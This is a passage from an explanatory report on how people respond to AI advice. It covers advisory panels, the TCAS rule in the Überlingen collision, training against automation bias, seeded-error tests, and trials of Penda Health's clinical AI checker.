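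This is weak support for offering second opinions on request. The researchers chose the comparison after the experiment, and people who ask for help may differ from others in ways that matching on age or education does not capture. The 31 people were also not good at choosing when to ask, requesting an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

### Panels of AI advisers

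A plant could get extra opinions more cheaply by installing several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people each made 50 predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time.

People's final answers were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one in the income task (73.7% correct instead of 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% instead of 64%), but there was no clear difference in the reoffending task. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one in any task. When the five split three to two, seeing their advice did not improve people's accuracy.

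Agreement within the panel strongly affected whether people changed their minds. The table shows disagreements between a participant and the majority of a three-AI panel:

| Task | Right advice adopted, panel unanimous | Right advice adopted, panel split | Own right answer kept, panel unanimous | Own right answer kept, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
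| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Participants could hardly tell right advice from wrong. For each task, the share of right advice they adopted and the share of right answers they kept add up to roughly 100%, whether the panel was unanimous or split. They were more willing to follow the majority when the panel was unanimous and less willing when an AI dissented.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect of unanimity partly to pressure to conform, but following a unanimous panel can also be sensible. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree. The AIs in the study were simple models trained on the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

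The evidence for social pressure is weak. Participants' average ratings of how much pressure they felt from the AI were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also tested 18 correlations to see whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent, changed their answers more often. Three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. In a further study with 88 new participants, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style did not clearly change accuracy or reliance.

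### Giving people and AI separate jobs

Another way to avoid disputes is to stop having a person and an AI judge the same thing. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes such a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who argue that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. In one version, the AI prepares the patient's history and the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist makes the diagnosis and the AI drafts the report. In a third, whole cases are divided between them, so the AI might clear normal scans alone and send the rest to a radiologist.

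Allocating cases saves the most work, but it removes the disagreements that could reveal an error. If the AI clears a scan that a radiologist would have questioned, nobody sees the conflict. To measure how often this happens, a hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans without knowing the AI's result. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs to test their models for dividing work between radiologists and AI. They suggest that a hospital might use different models for different tasks, such as letting the AI go first on overnight chest X-rays but not when teaching residents.

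### When there is no time to investigate

Pilots on a collision course may have less than a minute to act. Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS at high altitude warns the crew about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have suitable equipment, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The designers expected crews to respond at once, without asking the air traffic controller.

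On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Their recorders and the controller's radio give the following sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
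| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The two aircraft, both descending, collide |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the disagreement. When the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Five seconds before the collision, the copilot again mentioned the instruction to climb.

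Asking the controller would probably not have helped. He was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart, his visual conflict alert was off for maintenance, and he did not know what TCAS had told the crews. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, although it was approaching from the left.

The crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's flight manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing's operator had clear guidance to follow TCAS. Each crew followed its own rules, so both descended. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), lists the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS instruction among the immediate causes, and incomplete and partly contradictory international and company rules on TCAS among the underlying causes.

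The bureau concluded that a TCAS instruction must outrank the controller's. According to its report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system allows "only one procedure" after such an instruction, which is to follow it. One reason is that delay reduces the separation the aircraft can gain. An aircraft climbing at the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet every second, so a ten-second discussion loses 250 feet of separation. Another reason is that TCAS issues an instruction only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are not working well enough, so a conflict between TCAS and the controller is evidence that the controller's plan has gone wrong.

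Another reason for a fixed rule is that each crew's safety depends on what the other does, and even a crew with good judgment is easier to avoid if it is predictable. If each crew departed from its instruction 10% of the time, independently of the other, at least one would do so in 19% of encounters.

A rule does not guarantee that pilots will follow it. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL was preparing when the collision happened, described seven encounters. In five, poor responses to TCAS made the situation less safe, and in two, accurate responses greatly improved it. In one encounter, a busy controller had given an instruction opposite to TCAS's. EUROCONTROL selected these cases as lessons, so they don't show how often pilots comply. Measuring that would take flight-recorder data from all encounters, including the many in which the crew obeyed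 and nothing further happened.

The case for such a rule is much weaker when there is time to check. If the plant's pressure rises slowly over ten minutes, operators can read the gauge after a leak warning before deciding whether to isolate the exchanger. If the pressure could burst a pipe within a minute, the plant should have operators isolate the exchanger first and find the cause afterwards. This is easier to justify when a missed leak would do far more harm than a needless isolation. The engineers would need to decide in advance which readings trigger the rule and make sure that the shift supervisor's instructions and the operator's manual do not contradict it.

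## Training, feedback and follow-up

When there is time to read the gauge, the plant still depends on its operators to go and check it. The plant could tell them that the AI is sometimes wrong, show them its mistakes in a simulator, teach them to interpret the pressure curve and the gauge, or drill them until checking becomes a habit. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. An operator can know that the AI makes mistakes and still not leave the control room to check the gauge, and one who checks it every time gains little if they can't interpret the reading.

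### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

AI-literacy courses can teach people about AI without changing how they use its advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. A higher score doesn't show that someone will check the advice they get. In the trial discussed earlier, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes, physicians with AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

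In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, combined with practice. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence.

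The ratings are weak evidence for that, since a student who changed an answer because of the chatbot should call it influential whether the change turned out well or badly. The results also can't show whether the lecture helped, because all the students had it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For that, operators need to know how often the AI has been right when it disagreed with operators, preferably for each kind of alarm. A warning that "the AI can make mistakes" is not enough, because it is true both of an AI that is right in 69% of disagreements and of one that is right in 92%, and the $500 water sample was worth taking only with the less accurate one.

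### Meeting the AI's errors in training

The space-capsule simulation described earlier was part of a series of experiments in Berlin, several of which tested whether trainees should see the aid make errors before they start work. In one experiment with 24 participants, half saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. That is about five people, too few to show reliably whether the training reduced the number misled.

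In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe a companion experiment with a different kind of error. During training, the aid failed to announce two of ten faults to half of the 23 students whose results they analyzed. In the later test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Only told that the aid could fail | Met missed faults in training |
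|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Necessary readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the plant more closely, but they checked its diagnoses no better than the other students did. In the earlier experiment, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more, but they did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. People apparently learned to distrust the specific function that had failed. This is reasonable, because an aid can be good at diagnosing faults and bad at noticing them. A course therefore has to include each kind of error that matters, which is feasible for a leak advisory but much harder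 for a general-purpose adviser like Penda's.

On the second missed fault, the students without the training did about as well as the trained group. They had already met one missed fault during the test and learned the same lesson from it. Such training can teach operators that lesson before they overlook a fault in a real plant.

The effect can last for at least two hours. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives more detail on the experiment in which half of 88 students saw the aid fail at the start. Among those who then worked for two hours, trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, but never reached the level of students who had not seen it fail. They also checked more than those students until the end. The two students who followed a later wrong diagnosis despite the early failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses in between. None of the 22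 who had seen only five did so. With only two such students, the difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if the effect wears off, which matters because operators may work with the same AI for years.

Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis less often. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is therefore too pessimistic if its statement that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" means that training does nothing, but it is right if it means that some bias remains.

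Unlike many operators, these trainees could also settle nearly every question by checking the readings in the capsule, so a student who distrusted the aid could find out whether it was right. If the plant's gauge is out of service, the same distrust may just lead operators to reject more advice, both correct and incorrect.

### Seeding errors into daily work

Airports can test baggage screeners continually on the job with threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A message reveals that the threat was fake whether or not the screener flags the bag, so the screener learns within seconds whether they were right. The airport also gets a detection rate for each screener, which it couldn't calculate from real threats because they are far too rare.

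A plant could similarly have the AI report a leak when engineers know that the exchanger is sound, and see whether the operator goes to the gauge. Doing this safely and usefully would take several things that baggage screening gets almost for free:

- Someone has to know the right answer. A radiology department could slip old scans with known outcomes into the worklist, each with wrong advice attached.
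- The system has to reveal the error after the operator decides but before anyone acts on it, for example before the valves close or the patient gets a drug.
- The wrong advice has to resemble the AI's own mistakes. An operator who learns to spot crude planted errors may still miss subtle real ones.
- The tests should include surprising advice that is right. Otherwise, an operator could score perfectly by rejecting everything that looks odd.

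Nobody could safely test for missed warnings by hiding a real leak from the operator, so those tests belong in a simulator.

Too many seeded errors could also lead operators to reject sound advice. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time and the operator 80% of the time. In 1,000 real alarms they would disagree 212 times, and the AI would be right in 196 of those cases. Adding 40 alarms with seeded errors would create about 32 more disagreements, with the AI wrong in all of them. The AI would then be right in 80% of disagreements instead of 92%, and the odds in its favor would fall from about 12 to 1 to about 4 to 1. A contrary reading from the old gauge divides the odds by 5.7, which is enough to justify overruling the AI at 4 to 1 but not at 12 to 1. Operators who adapted to the tests would therefore start overruling the AI on real alarms when it was probably right. Keeping the tests rare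 and showing operators the AI's record on real alarms would limit this.

### Finding out who was right

Seeded errors are useful partly because operators often don't find out whether they or the AI were right in a real disagreement. The isolated exchanger may never be inspected, and a missed cancer may take years to appear. The answer may reach someone else, such as the pathologist who examines the biopsy or the engineer on the next shift.

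Partial feedback can mislead. In 260 disagreements, the operator in the earlier example follows 85% of the AI's right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Suppose the plant learns the true cause only when the operator follows the AI.

| What the operator did | Disagreements | AI was right | Does the operator find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 209 | 153 (73%) | Yes |
| Rejected the AI's advice | 51 | 27 (53%) | No |

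The operator sees the AI being wrong 56 times and never learns that more than half of their own rejections were mistakes. To correct this, the plant would have to investigate a random sample of disagreements, whichever way the operator decided them. Fifty cases would be enough for a rough estimate. If the AI is right in 69% of disagreements, a sample of that size would usually give a figure between 56% and 82%. One operator might take a year to meet 50 disagreements, so pooling cases across operators makes sense when measuring the AI.

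Feedback based on rates is also fairer than feedback on single outcomes. An operator who sensibly follows an AI that is right in 92% of disagreements will sometimes be wrong, and a supervisor who discusses only those cases may teach the operator to stop following it. The re-analysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues, discussed earlier, only tentatively supports the idea that feedback after each case helps people work with AI.

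### Coaching clinicians at Penda

Penda Health instead told its clinicians how often they left the AI's warnings unresolved. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, it switched on its background checker for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The checker ran silently for the others, which showed what warnings they would have received. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, over 39,849 patient visits.

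Much of the preparation went into deciding what should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs did, because clinicians can't choose tests sensibly without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, but Penda relaxed that rule because following it would have changed clinicians' work too much. An early fault meant that acknowledging an alert triggered another check, which could produce another alert before the clinician had finished typing.

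Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. At the start, this was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts, judged most of them sound, and began to promote the tool actively in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Managers praised clinicians who did well and showed clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

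Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, the system was often too slow to give advice in time, and red alerts did not always appear. Penda fixed these problems at about the time the coaching began. It also taught clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines. The campaign did not have a lasting effect on everyone. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates got down to zero, while those with the highest rates got worse again towards the end.

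To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
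| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These reductions are relative. In absolute terms, they correspond to about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14 after coaching began. Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions in the later period as evidence that active promotion matters. That is plausible, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the differences between periods in diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance, and errors in choosing tests fell slightly less in the later period.

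The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. By the end, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the apparent improvement may come from better record-keeping. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether there was an error.

OpenAI, whose model GPT-4o powers the checker, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. The company also advised on the tool's development, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). The tool was assigned at random and the raters did not know who had it, which protects against some kinds of bias, but an evaluation by people with less at stake would be more convincing.

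### Compliance or investigation

A clinician can clear a red alert by re-examining the patient and correcting the diagnosis, or by changing the record until the warning disappears. The checker processes only the text, so both lower the left-in-red rate equally. Praising clinicians for a low rate therefore rewards agreement with the AI, whether or not they investigated the disagreement.

The color of the final alert did carry information about quality. Korom and colleagues report how often the physicians found an error in visits that ended in each color:

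| Type of error | Final alert red | Final alert yellow | Final alert green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choosing tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For tests, Penda could learn nothing from the alert color. For treatment the color was a useful guide, but by the physicians' standard about a third of the treatments that ended in red had no serious error, and about a third of those that ended in green had one. A clinician who worked only to clear alerts would be under pressure to change some sound treatments and could feel reassured about some bad ones. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. In such a case the clinician should be able to leave the alert red without getting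 a worse score.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians did more than comply. The share of visits in which the AI's initial check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but did not fall among the others, so those with the tool were avoiding some problems before the AI flagged them. They may have learned better medicine, or they may have learned what to write in a record to avoid a red result. Visits were also longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, and the gap grew with the number of checks. Clinicians may have spent the extra time investigating or typing.

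Compliance can still be good for patients if the advice is good. In the later trial of the same tool by Agweyu and colleagues, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. A clinician who obeyed every alert would have followed those 42 too, but 42 is small compared with the 232 alerts that clinicians did not follow at all.

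The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified, so the clinicians left a lot of good advice unused. Penda could find out whether clinicians investigate by looking separately at the 42 bad alerts. Clinicians who had learned to investigate rather than comply should reject most of them. It would be better to praise clinicians for the share of their responses that reviewers judge correct, including well-founded rejections. Measuring this would take more work, but reviewers could do it on a sample.

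### Whether patients benefited

Penda's rollout had shown no clear difference in how patients felt eight days after a visit. Agweyu and colleagues tested outcomes more thoroughly in a randomized trial. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and the 103 clinicians worked either with or without the tool. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

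Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return unwell, the raw percentages compare groups with different risks.

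The confidence interval ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small benefit or no effect remains possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious because most patients recover anyway. Detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

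Experts again gave higher ratings to the records of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. However, the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the ratings may partly reflect the AI's writing. Correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve.

The trial doesn't settle whether Penda's coaching helped patients, because it compared clinicians with and without the tool rather than with and without coaching. It added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool for months and may have kept what they had learned, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in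 the trial's design or analysis.

### Keeping the skill to check

Whatever their incentives, people can check AI advice only as well as they can interpret what they find. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, so they may have been better at spotting its errors or less willing to follow it. In the small study by Atman and colleagues, the more advanced residents were also better at resisting wrong advice.

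Novices may also gain little from good advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 inexperienced medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, but the correct ones did not significantly raise it. Practice at diagnosis may help such students more than a lesson about AI.

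Operators can also lose skill if the AI does most of the work. Suppose years of relying on the AI lower the plant operator's own accuracy from 80% to 70%, and their accuracy after taking a water sample from 95% to 85%. If the AI is 90% accurate, it is now right in 79% of disagreements, up from 69%. Taking a sample then improves accuracy by about 6 percentage points over deferring to the AI, instead of 26, and the sample's value falls from about $2,600 to about $560, barely more than its $500 cost. As the operator's skill declines, deferring makes more sense, which gives them even less practice.

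Agweyu and colleagues warn of such a loss of skill and cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Before four Polish centers introduced AI, experienced endoscopists there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

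Critics object that comparing two periods can't isolate the effect of the AI. The endoscopists did many more colonoscopies in total in the later period, so they may have been more rushed or tired, and the patients may have differed. The periods were also only about three months long, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The endoscopists may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively without it. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the patient would be no better off. The study didn't test how the endoscopists handled wrong advice.

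Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from their AI, whereas the endoscopists may have lost some skill. One possible reason is that Penda's tool gives feedback after clinicians have written down their own decisions, so they keep practicing, while a colonoscopy AI marks suspicious spots as the doctor searches. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show this. A workplace could check whether its own staff are gaining or losing skill by regularly having them handle some cases without AI. The plant's operators could diagnose one in twenty simulated alarms without it, which would keep them in practice and give the plant an up-to-date figure for their accuracy.
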